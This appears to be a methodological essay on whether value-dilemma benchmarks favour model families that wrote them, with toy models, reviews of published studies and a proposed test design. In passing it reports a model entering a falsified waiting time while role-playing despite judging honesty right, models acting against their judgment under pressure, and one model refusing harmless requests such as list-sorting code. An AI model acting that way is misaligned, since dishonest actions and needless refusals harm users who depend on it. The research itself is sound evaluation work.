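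*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that a mixture of consistent orders can also produce cycles. Suppose a respondent ranks Privacy first, then Truthfulness, then Care on a third of the dilemmas. On another third it ranks Truthfulness first, then Care, then Privacy, and on the rest it ranks Care first, then Privacy, then Truthfulness. Privacy then beats Truthfulness, Truthfulness beats Care, and Care beats Privacy, each two thirds of the time. If a related generator always frames its stories in a way that evokes the first order, the cycle disappears on home items. Repeating the questions would not remove the cycle on away items, because it doesn't come from chance.

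Some cycles don't reflect a model's values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models that strongly favored one position in the list of options were more likely to have cyclic preferences. More capable models had fewer cycles in both sets of comparisons. After the researchers excluded models with strong position biases, this trend weakened in one set and could have been chance in the other.

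Value tags can also create a home-field advantage. A ranking of values predicts a respondent's choices well only if the tags name the considerations that influence those choices. If the tagger comes from the respondent's family and divides situations into values the same way, the respondent will look more principled than a model that ranks its values just as firmly but divides situations differently.

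Taggers can disagree a lot about which values are at stake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to map 200 everyday dilemmas onto basic human values. Only 37 dilemmas remained after the researchers required both models to name the same pair of values, although other requirements may have removed some of the rest. The disagreement means the choice of tagger could matter a lot, but it doesn't show that either model would favour its own family.

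### Aligned

An alignment score needs a standard, which is sometimes a reference answer or a developer's specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Chiu, Wang and colleagues drew their 16 value classes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, so the categories come from two of the companies whose models they tested. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each action with any of seven risky behaviours it involved, such as deception, power seeking or privacy violation. A model therefore scores as making few risky choices if it usually avoids the actions Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled.

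Such labels can serve as an answer key that favors the family that wrote them. Suppose families A and B label the risky action in 100 dilemmas. They agree on 80 and choose opposite actions on the other 20. Each family's model avoids the action that its own family considers risky 90% of the time. A's model then scores 90% with A's labels, but only 74% with B's (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). B's model scores 74% with A's labels and 90% with B's. Each model's answers are the same under both sets of labels, so the difference between its two scores comes entirely from the labels.

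The size of this effect depends on how many cases the model families disagree on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each write half of a set of scenarios in which one option clearly breaks a moral norm. The other company's model then labelled the right option. Its label matched the intended one in 262 of 288 scenarios, and in 23 of the other 26 it preferred a neutral option, such as asking for advice. If families took opposite sides in only 1% of cases, the 16-point difference in the example would shrink to less than one point. Labels are therefore a much smaller problem for clear violations than for true dilemmas, where both actions are defensible.

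Another possible standard is the respondent's own judgment. Reblitz-Richardson asked each model what a person in the scenario should do, and separately put the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital worker, could falsify a waiting time to secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should report the true time, but when it played her part, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. This measure doesn't treat the generator's opinion as correct, but whoever wrote the scenario still decides which option counts as a violation.

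How well a model appears to act on its judgment also depends on how many of the dilemmas are close calls. OLMo-3's stated judgment changed on 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson used a paraphrase. If a home item made the right option more obvious, the model could therefore seem better at acting on its judgment, partly because the judgment was steadier.

### Balanced dilemmas may favour other families

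So far, home items have pulled harder on the generator's relatives, but the usual instructions to generators could have the opposite effect. Chiu, Wang and colleagues asked for dilemmas with no definite answer, and the prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) told generators to avoid an obviously correct answer. A generator that follows such an instruction has to judge when the two sides are equal, and it may judge by its own priorities.

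Suppose a dilemma's pull towards hiding the fall is the weight a model gives to freedom times the freedom at stake, minus the weight it gives to safety times the safety at stake. Family A gives freedom a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Family B gives both a weight of 1.5. To balance the dilemma, A's generator might put, say, 1 unit of freedom and 2 units of safety at stake, while B's generator puts 1.5 units of each at stake.

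| Respondent | Pull of A's dilemma | Pull of B's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Family B | 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 0 |

Each model chooses almost at random between the two actions at home and usually favors one of them away. Its two answers agree 50% of the time at home and 70% away, so the double difference is (0.50 − 0.70) − (0.70 − 0.50) = −0.40, which means both families have a home disadvantage in consistency. The models would also form more accidental cycles at home and choose the riskier action there about half the time, whichever action that was.

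This prediction assumes that generators are good at writing dilemmas they find evenly balanced, and *Right vs. Right* suggests that they often aren't. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet each wrote about half of its dilemmas, all of which involve a conflict between two values. A respondent that had no leaning and answered each form independently would give the same answer to all four forms of a dilemma only 12.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 82.7% of the dilemmas. Even if it answered consistently on every GPT-written dilemma, it must also have done so on about 65% of those written by Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the Claude-written dilemmas were therefore not close calls for a newer Claude model.

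Balance could still matter in sets with stricter instructions or better generators. The two effects can also occur in the same set, because a generator may balance the stakes by its own priorities while describing them in terms that models in its family can easily apply. So a double difference near zero could mean that neither effect exists or that they cancel out.

### Choosing the hardest dilemmas

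Researchers often generate more dilemmas than they need and keep the most difficult or revealing ones. If they judge difficulty by one model's answers, that model will look worse on the selected items than on the full set.

Suppose half the dilemmas have a pull of 0.5 on A's model and half have a pull of 3. Two answers from the model to the same dilemma then agree 72% of the time on average. Researchers ask the model each dilemma twice and keep only the dilemmas on which its two answers differ. About 84% of the dilemmas they keep have the weaker pull, and when the model answers the kept dilemmas afresh, its agreement rate falls to 59%. The answers of a model from another family, whose pulls are unrelated to those of A's model, will still agree 72% of the time. If A's model also wrote the dilemmas, the selection has created a home disadvantage.

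Reblitz-Richardson measured how much this kind of selection can distort a result, first calculating how much more probability each model gave to the wrong option when acting than when judging, then subtracting the same difference in a version of the scenario without pressure to do wrong. A result of zero means pressure did not widen the gap between judgment and action. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the calculation on scenarios chosen for each model because its actions in them were mixed or went against its judgment.

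| Model | All 586 scenarios | Scenarios chosen by its own actions | After correcting for the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.008 | 0.187 | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.001 | 0.052 | −0.001 |

Pressure had no detectable effect on Tulu 3 or GPT-OSS-20B across the full set of scenarios, but it appeared to have one on the scenarios selected using their own actions. The correction applied the same selection rule to the versions without pressure, which removed the apparent effect for both models. The corrected value for Qwen2.5 could be due to chance.

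Keeping only dilemmas on which models disagree can also make the generator's family look unsteady. Two unrelated models might firmly agree on telling the daughter, while the generator's relative is undecided because the generator balanced the story by its own priorities. The filter keeps this dilemma because the undecided model will disagree with the others about half the time, but it drops dilemmas on which all three firmly agree.

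Selecting which dilemmas to count can also make models look better. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh calculated value preferences only from dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer to all four forms. If a model chose truth over loyalty 62% of the time and its four answers were independent, it would choose truth in 88% of the unanimous cases. Real answers are not independent, so the distortion may be smaller. But the rule also gives each model its own set of dilemmas, which makes comparisons between home and away items harder to interpret.

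### From benchmarks to dilemmas

The argument that benchmark bias should also appear in value studies needs four premises:

1. Generators favour themselves on scored tests.
2. Dilemmas contain the same sources of bias.
3. Those sources affect consistency, order or alignment more in the generator's family than in others.
4. The effect is large enough to change a study's conclusions.

Yuan and colleagues provide good evidence that generators favour themselves on some scored tests. Xu and colleagues found almost no advantage for English source texts with an outside grader, and their result is probably a better guide to value dilemmas, most of which are in English.

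Dilemmas have only some of the sources of bias found in tests with correct answers. Wrong answer keys were the largest source in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but a forced choice with no correct answer has no answer key. A study of consistency doesn't need a substitute for one. A study of value rankings usually needs tags, and a study of alignment needs risk labels or reference answers. These can favor a respondent that shares the generator's opinions. A judge can also introduce bias, depending on its task. When Huang had models explain their decisions freely and used judges from two families only to record which action the models had chosen, the judges agreed 99.3% of the time.

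Biases from the generator's phrasing and choice of content carry over more directly from scored tests to dilemmas. They were small in scored tests but could be larger in dilemmas, because a vivid description of an injury can change which action seems better, while the wording of a sum doesn't change its answer.

The least supported premise is that these sources affect the generator's own family more than other families. Context changes models' choices, but often in the same direction across models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues put ten models under pressure to make an immediate, binding choice. All ten models gave more priority to security and less to pleasure, and across the ten values studied, an average of 8.1 models moved in the majority direction. A generator that writes urgent dilemmas would therefore shift most models' answers in the same direction, which is a generator effect rather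 than a home-field advantage.

When models do respond differently, their family often doesn't predict how. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was strongly biased towards the word "no", while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest bias towards "yes" of any model tested. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained model, but only Llama acted against its own judgment more often under pressure, apparently because their later training differed. These results don't rule out a family effect among models that one company trains towards the same specification.

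Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo-3's behaviour on Claude-written and GPT-written scenarios. OLMo-3 belongs to neither family, so the comparison can reveal a generator effect but not a home-field advantage. In the scenarios selected by its own actions, OLMo-3 acted against its judgment in 15% of the Claude-written cases and 23% of the GPT-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference seemed much larger in scenarios about favouring one's own group, where it did so in none of the 11 Claude-written cases and 5 of the 13 GPT-written ones. But those figures counted only the majority action in each scenario. When Reblitz-Richardson used the probabilities of the options instead, the average gap was 0.13 for the Claude-written cases and 0.22 for the GPT-written ones. Having each generator paraphrase the other's scenarios produced no detectable change, although with 20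 pairs in each direction the test could have missed a modest one.

A home-field advantage could change a study's conclusions if the results are close enough. In *Right vs. Right*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3 70B by 5 percentage points in agreement across all four forms. Since a Claude model wrote about half the dilemmas, the home-field advantage on that half would have to be about 10 points to account for the whole lead. The only comparable figure, the double difference of about 6 points in *RoleConflictBench*, is about 3 points per family if split evenly. An advantage of that size would add only about 1.5 points to Claude's overall score.

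Value rankings can change more easily, because neighbouring values often have similar ratings. A pull of 1 in the toy model equals about 174 Elo points. If home items added a pull of 0.1 towards Privacy in every conflict, Privacy would gain about 17 points on each opponent, enough to overtake a value that leads it by 10. To change the ranking much, the extra pull would have to favour the same value across dilemmas. If it favoured Privacy in some and Truthfulness in others, the respondent could look more consistent while its value ranking stayed almost the same.

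## What published dilemma sets can and cannot show

No known value study publishes scores for three or more model families on dilemmas written by each of those families. *RoleConflictBench* comes closest, but its double difference of about 6 points is based on only two families and compares how closely their choices follow urgency.

Other well-known sets contain parts of the comparison.

| Dilemma set | Generators | Respondents related to a generator | Unrelated respondents |
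|---|---|---|---|
| AIRiskDilemmas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude models | GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and others |
| Stress-testing scenarios | Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | Five Claude and five OpenAI models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| *Right vs. Right* | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude and GPT models | Llama 3 70B, among others |
| *Principled Under Pressure* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 |

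With the sets that used two or three generator models, researchers could separate how steady a respondent is in general from how well the dilemmas suit it, but the main results pool dilemmas from all the generators.

### Claude and GPT-4o swap places

The published figures that look most like a home-field advantage come from AIRiskDilemmas. Chiu, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's choices in dilemmas are more consistent than its statements about its values. For the choices, they used Krippendorff's alpha to compare a model's value rankings across five common settings. For the statements, they wrote five question templates, such as "Which is more important to uphold", filled each with every pair of values in both orders to make 1,200 questions in total, and measured the agreement between templates.

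| Respondent | Claude-written dilemmas | Researchers' templates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.762 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.629 |

Claude is more consistent than GPT-4o on dilemmas written by a model from its own family (0.762 vs. 0.692) but less consistent on questions written by people (0.550 vs. 0.629). The double difference is 0.070 − (−0.079) = 0.149. A home-field advantage for Claude would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

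The main problem is that the two columns differ in much more than authorship. A template question only names two values, while a dilemma is a story that never names the values. The two methods also produce very different rankings. Both models ranked Privacy 14th out of 16 in the templates and first in the dilemmas, and the correlation between a model's two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. A model's priorities could easily be much firmer under one method than under the other.

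A change of format can shift a model's priorities. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) describes ConflictScope, a pipeline that generates conflicts between any values a researcher supplies and can present them as multiple-choice questions or as conversations with a simulated user. Models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones such as user autonomy, in the conversations than in the multiple-choice questions.

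The two alphas also measure different kinds of consistency: across settings in the dilemmas and across wordings in the templates. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is sensitive to wording but not to setting, it will swap places with GPT-4o no matter who wrote the dilemmas.

Another possible cause is the order of the options. The templates present each pair of values in both orders, but in AIRiskDilemmas Action 1 is always to take the proposed action and Action 2 is always not to take it. If the tagger usually lists Truthfulness as a value supporting Action 2 in all five settings, a respondent that always chose Action 2 without reading the story would rank Truthfulness high in every setting, and its alpha would be high too. A model that leans more strongly towards one action can therefore look more consistent on the dilemmas, but that lean would not help it on the templates.

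Chance may also have played a part, since the published alphas have no margins of error. If one value moves seven places in one of five identical rankings of 16 values, alpha falls from 1 to about 0.97. Claude's lead of 0.070 on the dilemmas is roughly equal to the drop from two such moves.

Over 20 models answered the dilemmas, and comparing their alphas would show whether Claude models stand out from the rest. If they did, it could still be because Claude models are more consistent on dilemmas in general, whoever wrote them. Testing this would require a second set in the same format, written by another model family.

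### What Claude's dilemmas show about every family

Most of the other findings from AIRiskDilemmas hold across all the model families, so they don't require a home-field advantage to explain them. Every flagship model ranked Privacy first or second. Chiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have all chosen to protect personal data, perhaps partly because the law requires it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have written stories in which the option that protects privacy is usually easy to choose. Dilemmas from a single generator are not enough to distinguish such a generator effect from a priority that all the models share.

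When the flagship models disagreed, at least one other model sided with Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked Care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it to a human overseer, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. If Claude interpreted these dilemmas unusually because a Claude model wrote them, GPT-4.1 would be unlikely to interpret them the same way.

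Models of different sizes in one family usually had similar rankings, in the GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families as well as in Claude. Models in the same family can therefore agree on dilemmas that another family wrote, so similar answers from Claude models to Claude's dilemmas do not by themselves show a home-field advantage.

General ability seems to explain some of the differences in consistency. For each of ten models, Chiu, Wang and colleagues compared how it ranked values when they concerned a human with how it ranked them when they concerned another AI. The two rankings were more alike in models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.85. Those ratings come from visitors' votes, so Claude's authorship of the dilemmas can't have raised them. Strong models may simply be more consistent, which would be a respondent effect.

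The best evidence that the value ratings measure something beyond fit with Claude's writing comes from HarmBench, a test of whether models help with requests such as planning cybercrime. Across 28 models, the ratings of six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on HarmBench, including Privacy (0.51) and Care (−0.48). Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. The 28 models include several sizes from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

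Generator effects can leave this kind of correlation intact. If Claude's stories raised every model's Privacy rating by 50 points, the order of the 28 models on Privacy would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A home-field advantage would change only the Claude models' ratings, which could weaken or strengthen the correlation but probably would not create it. The ratings can therefore be useful for comparing models even if Privacy ranks first partly because of the dilemmas themselves.

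### Two thirds of the scenarios came from Claude models

The stress-testing study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues is better suited to this question because it has generators from two companies and respondents from four. About two thirds of its more than 410,000 scenarios are home items for the five Claude respondents and one third for the five OpenAI respondents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 have none. If models scored 6 points higher on home items, pooled scores would rise by 4 points for Claude models, 2 for OpenAI models, and 0 for the other two. Using several generators dilutes the advantage, which cancels out only if every family has the same share of home items.

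A later analysis of 43,960 of these scenarios gives a rough test of whether such an advantage dominates the results. A researcher who signs as Tim on the Alignment Forum used a Bradley-Terry model to rank about 3,300 values for each respondent, correcting for scenarios that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had deliberately slanted towards one value. Tim then checked how often the ranking predicted the winning value in scenarios left out of the fit, where guessing would be right half the time.

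| Respondent | Approximate share of home items | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two thirds | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | One third | 63.9% |
| o3 | One third | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | One third | 62.4% |

(The shares assume that the generators are as evenly represented in this subset as in the full set.)

In the previous section's terms, these figures measure how principled a model looks. The most predictable model has no models from its family among the generators, while o3, which wrote a third of the scenarios, is near the bottom for predictability. GPT-4.1 mini, from the same family as o3, was predictable enough for Tim to choose it for a further experiment along with Grok 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences of 20 points or more between models are clearly not due mainly to who wrote the scenarios. There could still be a home-field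 advantage of a few points, because the analysis doesn't compare a model's results on different generators' scenarios.

A model from the same family as the generators could still disagree with most other models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points on the 0-to-6 scale from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 often complied when other models did not, for example by telling an undecided voter whom to vote for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refuse harmless requests, such as a student asking for code that sorts a list of numbers.

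The definition makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's place on that list more striking. Only seven of the other eleven models come from outside its family, so an outlier from Claude 3.5 Sonnet must also differ from at least two of the four other Claude models. The study includes no other model from Grok 4's family that could agree with it, which may partly explain why Grok 4 produced so many outliers.

The scenarios are public, and if the files record which model wrote each one, researchers could learn much more from them than from the published results. They would subtract each model family's score on o3's scenarios from its score on Claude's. Gemini and Grok models wrote none of the scenarios, so their difference estimates how much scores on the two sets differ without any home-field advantage. Suppose the difference is 1 point for Gemini and Grok, 4 for the Claude models and −1 for the OpenAI models.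 Claude's home-field advantage would then be 3 points and OpenAI's would be 2.

A researcher could also check whether Gemini and Grok give the same neutral point. The main weakness is that Claude 4 Opus scored all the answers, so any extra favouritism towards Claude models on scenarios written by Claude would inflate the result.

### A filter that favours splits between families

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues selected the 43,960 scenarios for disagreement rather than at random. They kept scenarios where the respondents' scores for at least one of the two values had a standard deviation of at least 1.5, then removed near-duplicates. As the previous section described, selecting for disagreement can affect other models in the generator's family. Here it also affects which disagreements remain, because ten of the twelve respondents come from two companies.

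If all five Claude models give one score and the other seven models give another, a gap of about 3 points is enough to pass the filter. If one model disagrees with eleven others that all agree, its score has to be more than 5 points from theirs. Splits between families therefore pass much more easily than disagreements by a single model.

One of the study's main findings, that models from different companies favour different values, comes from counting the values expressed in the filtered scenarios. Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often, OpenAI models expressed efficiency, and Gemini and Grok expressed "emotional depth". These differences are probably real, but they would look smaller in a random sample. A reader could also easily mistake them for a home-field advantage, although a Claude model that stresses ethical responsibility no matter who wrote the scenario has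 no such advantage.

The filter may also help explain Tim's results. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two most predictable models in the table, are also the most frequent outliers. Extreme answers make a scenario more likely to pass the filter, so the filtered set probably contains many scenarios on which these two models have strong and opposite preferences. This could partly explain why Tim found that Claude's and Grok's value rankings were negatively correlated.

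How scenarios are selected can change an alignment score by far more than any home-field advantage seen so far. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own specification. Judges flagged at least one of the five answers in 23.9% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 82.1% of scenarios selected because the OpenAI models disagreed. Some increase is inevitable, since very different answers are less likely to all be acceptable.

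With ConflictScope, Liu, Ghate and colleagues also aim for scenarios that divide models. They assess a set by how often a fixed group of models makes the same choice and how differently the models rate the actions. Because the same models answer every set, comparing sets can reveal a generator effect, but not a home-field advantage, since each measure gives one figure for the whole group. If a generator writes dilemmas that its relatives answer one way and all other models answer the other way, its set will score well for disagreement.

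### A strict judge or a biased one

The check against OpenAI's specification also shows that a difference between judges can easily look like favouritism. Three models judged 5,000 answers, all from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of them, and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. A reader who saw only these two results might conclude that o3 favoured its own family by nearly 13 percentage points.

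Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to neither family, found a problem with 36.5%. The simplest explanation is that Claude 4 Sonnet was strict and o3 judged much as a model from outside its family would. But the judges did not assess any answers from Claude or Gemini models against the same document, so o3 may normally be stricter than Gemini and have been more lenient with answers from its own family.

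The judges often disagreed about what the specification required. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to leaving out well-established science. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. A value study that relies on a single judge could therefore get a noticeably different alignment score with a judge from another family, even if neither judge favours models from its own family.

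### Scenarios that a generator refuses to write

Some dilemmas are missing from a set because the model generating it refused to write them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues requested three versions of a scenario for each of 150,000 pairs of values, or 450,000 in total. After removing refusals and incomplete scenarios, they had a little over 410,000, almost 9% fewer. They note that serious biological and chemical risks are under-represented because safety measures blocked many of those requests.

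A model's refusals to write some dilemmas could create a home-field advantage independently of style or priorities. A model that refuses to write about a topic will probably also refuse to answer questions about it, so its own set will lack some of the dilemmas it would have refused to answer.

Suppose families A and B each refuse a tenth of all topics, with no overlap. A's generator writes nothing on the topics A refuses, so A's model refuses none of A's items. The topics B refuses make up 11% of A's set, so B's model refuses 11% of A's items. The reverse holds for B's items. Each model therefore looks more helpful on its own family's items, although it treats each topic the same way in both sets. If both families refuse the same topics, the effect disappears, and both sets are milder for every model.

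Real model families differ in what they refuse. On chemical risks, the OpenAI models in the study often refused outright. On biology, Claude 4 Opus refused far more than usual because Anthropic had added a separate filter, which blocked even a request for a plan to study synthetic biology. No known study has measured whether such differences affect home and away scores.

Researchers can also lose topics before any scenario is written. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used ConflictScope to test values from Anthropic's constitution, but left out some, such as not posing an existential threat to humanity, because models refused to write the examples of bad behaviour that the study needed. Reblitz-Richardson lost less to refusals by asking again. A generator still refused to paraphrase four scenarios, so the other company's model paraphrased them, and the data record this exception.

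### Two authors in one set

*Right vs. Right* suits a comparison by generator because it tested models from the same family as each generator, as well as models from other families. However, the consistency figures in the previous section combine dilemmas from both generators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82.7%, for example, could be the average of two equal scores or of 88% on Claude's dilemmas and 77% on GPT-3.5's.

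Splitting the set would give about 865 dilemmas per generator. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5, that is enough to detect a double difference of roughly 6 points, about the size found in *RoleConflictBench*. Using all the respondents would make the estimate more precise, but there would still be only two generators.

Before collecting any data, Reblitz-Richardson decided to treat any result that differed between scenarios written by Claude and those written by GPT as an anomaly, and to report it separately for each model's scenarios. Under this rule, the apparent difference in OLMo-3's behaviour on scenarios about favouring one's own group counted as an anomaly. The difference shrank when a finer measure replaced the majority vote.

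Faulty labels do not seem to explain that difference. Reblitz-Richardson read the 24 scenarios without seeing who had written them or which option was meant to be right, and agreed with the intended label on 10 of the 11 Claude-written scenarios and 11 of the 13 GPT-written ones.

In the same study, GPT-5.5 wrote half the scenarios, and one of the five respondents, GPT-OSS-20B, is also an OpenAI model. The other four come from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B's results on the two halves with those of the other four would give an estimate of its home-field advantage. The study has no Claude respondent, so the same comparison cannot be made for Claude's family.

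The estimate would also be imprecise. For GPT-OSS-20B, the effect of pressure across all 586 scenarios has a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.008, so the difference between two halves of that set would be uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. No model showed an effect of pressure larger than 0.028 on the full set, so a home-field advantage would have to be about as large as the effect of pressure itself to be detected.

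### Comparing a model with itself

Some questions about values are much less exposed to a home-field advantage because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained Olmo and Qwen models to follow one value at a time, and measured how this changed their support for 66 values. They used 11,188 scenarios, which were what remained of about 40,000 after filtering for quality. If a model supports a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, its score is

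(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If support for honesty rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the score is 0.40. If being related to the generator adds 0.05 to the model's support both times, the score becomes (0.75 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.44. The advantage cancels in the numerator and only slightly changes the denominator.

The cancellation fails if training changes how closely the model is related to the generator. In one of the two training methods, the Olmo and Qwen models learned from answers that a Qwen model wrote, so the Olmo models became more closely related to Qwen between the two measurements. If a Qwen model had also written or scored the scenarios, part of the apparent change in the Olmo models' values could have come from that closer relationship.

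## How a value study can test for the advantage and reduce it

Most value studies compare different models with each other, so the advantage may not cancel out. A study can measure it by having models from several families write dilemmas from the same seeds and having models from all those families answer every dilemma. No known study has done this for values, but benchmark researchers have tried most parts of this design.

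### One test, step by step

1. Collect seeds that none of the participating families wrote, such as pairs from Schwartz's list of basic values.
2. Send every seed to one generator from each family, with the same prompt, format and length limit. If a generator refuses a seed or writes an unusable dilemma, drop that seed from every family's set.
3. Have every respondent answer every dilemma in a new conversation, once with each order of the options. Include the generators and at least one other model from each family.
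4. Score the answers without a judge from the respondent's family.
5. Estimate how much higher scores are when generator and respondent share a family, after allowing for respondent and generator effects, and check whether chance could explain the difference.

A seed fixes which values conflict, but each generator picks its own characters, setting and stakes. Given the seed *privacy* and *protection*, one generator might write the care-home dilemma and another a story about a school counsellor. If one generator refuses a seed, dropping that seed for all generators stops a model family from skipping the topics its own models would refuse to discuss. This also removes the most sensitive topics from the test, so researchers should count refusals and report them separately.

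Free-form answers need a judge to score them. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, uses a panel of judges and drops any judge from the same company as the model under test. Respondents are therefore scored by different panels, some stricter than others, which could distort an ordinary ranking. This matters less here because the same panel scores a respondent's answers to every family's dilemmas, so the panel's general strictness becomes part of the respondent effect. The panel may still include models from the generator's family, so a judge from a family not otherwise used in the study is better if one is available.

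Studies of alignment also need labels for the risky or recommended action. If models from several families vote on the labels, the respondent's own family should be excluded. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of this exclusion in a test of medical answers whose reference verdicts came from five families. Excluding the judge's own family raised the measured self-preference ratio from 1.00 to at least 1.26 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.54 to at least 1.67 for GPT-5, because some of the family's mistakes had counted as correct when its vote was included.

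### Estimating the same-family term

The analysis adds one term to the respondent and generator effects:

score = overall mean + respondent effect + generator effect + γ × (same family) + error

The "same family" variable is 1 for home items and 0 for away items, so γ is the average home-field advantage. With two families, γ equals half the double difference. Adding a term for models answering dilemmas they wrote themselves would show whether a dilemma's generator gains more than other models in its family.

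*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) shows that a simpler calculation can be misleading. Models from five families wrote most of this test of wine knowledge, and Khudov subtracted each respondent's accuracy on other questions from its accuracy on its own family's. Anthropic's models did 9 to 10 percentage points better on their own family's questions, OpenAI's did about equally well on both, and Google's did 6 to 10 points worse on their own. But Google's questions were harder for every family, which is a generator effect, while Anthropic's were easier only for Anthropic's models. A single γ would average Anthropic's advantage with the other families' results, so researchers should also publish the whole grid of scores.

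Dilemmas from one seed tend to be easy or hard together, so researchers should resample whole seeds, with all their dilemmas and answers, and recalculate γ each time to see how much it depends on the choice of seeds. A separate permutation test can check whether same-family pairs stand out from other pairs. Researchers keep the scores but shuffle which respondent family counts as "home" for which generator, and recalculate γ for every arrangement. If few arrangements give a γ as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

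Żatuchin used this test on the product, research-paper and film choices described earlier. Five models can be arranged in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. With four families the smallest is 1/24, or 0.042, and with three it is 1/6, or 0.17. A value study therefore needs at least four families to reach the usual 5% level with this test. If a family has several respondents, the shuffle should keep them together, because they are not independent examples of a family.

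Treating every answer as independent can make a weak result look certain. When Żatuchin did so, the own-model advantage across all three datasets was 3.9 standard errors from zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.14. The scores of individual model pairs varied about four times as much as expected from the number of answers, so thousands of answers contained far less information about model pairs than the same number of independent answers would have.

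### How many dilemmas and how many families

The simplest calculation assumes two families, independent scores and no variation except from sampling dilemmas. Suppose the outcome is whether a respondent gives a consistent answer, yes or no, and about 80% of answers are consistent. With n dilemmas per generator, the double difference has this standard error:

√(4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.8/√n

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level when the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a double difference of 0.05 therefore takes (2.8 × 0.8/0.05)², or about 2,000, dilemmas per generator, and detecting one of 0.10 takes about 500. Because both respondents answer the same dilemmas, some of the sampling error may cancel, so slightly fewer dilemmas could be enough.

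The real requirement could be much larger, because pairs of models also differ in ways that extra dilemmas don't average out. Żatuchin estimated that this variation had a standard deviation of 0.037 per score. With k models that each write and answer, the standard error of γ is then

√((0.037² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1))

where p is the typical score. For two models, this cannot fall below 0.037, so the standard error of the double difference cannot fall below 0.074. A double difference of 0.05 would be lost in the noise even with a million dilemmas.

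Adding models helps more. The next table gives the chance of detecting a γ of 0.05, equivalent to a double difference of 0.10, with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Models that write and answer | Answers per pair | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 92% |

A study with eight models and 200 answers per pair needs 12,800 answers in total. One with five models and 1,000 answers per pair needs 25,000 and has a slightly lower chance of detecting the effect. Smaller effects soon become impractical to detect. By the formula above, a double difference of 0.05 would take about 20 models, even with 2,000 dilemmas from each. The double difference of about 6 points in *RoleConflictBench* would be nearly as hard to confirm.

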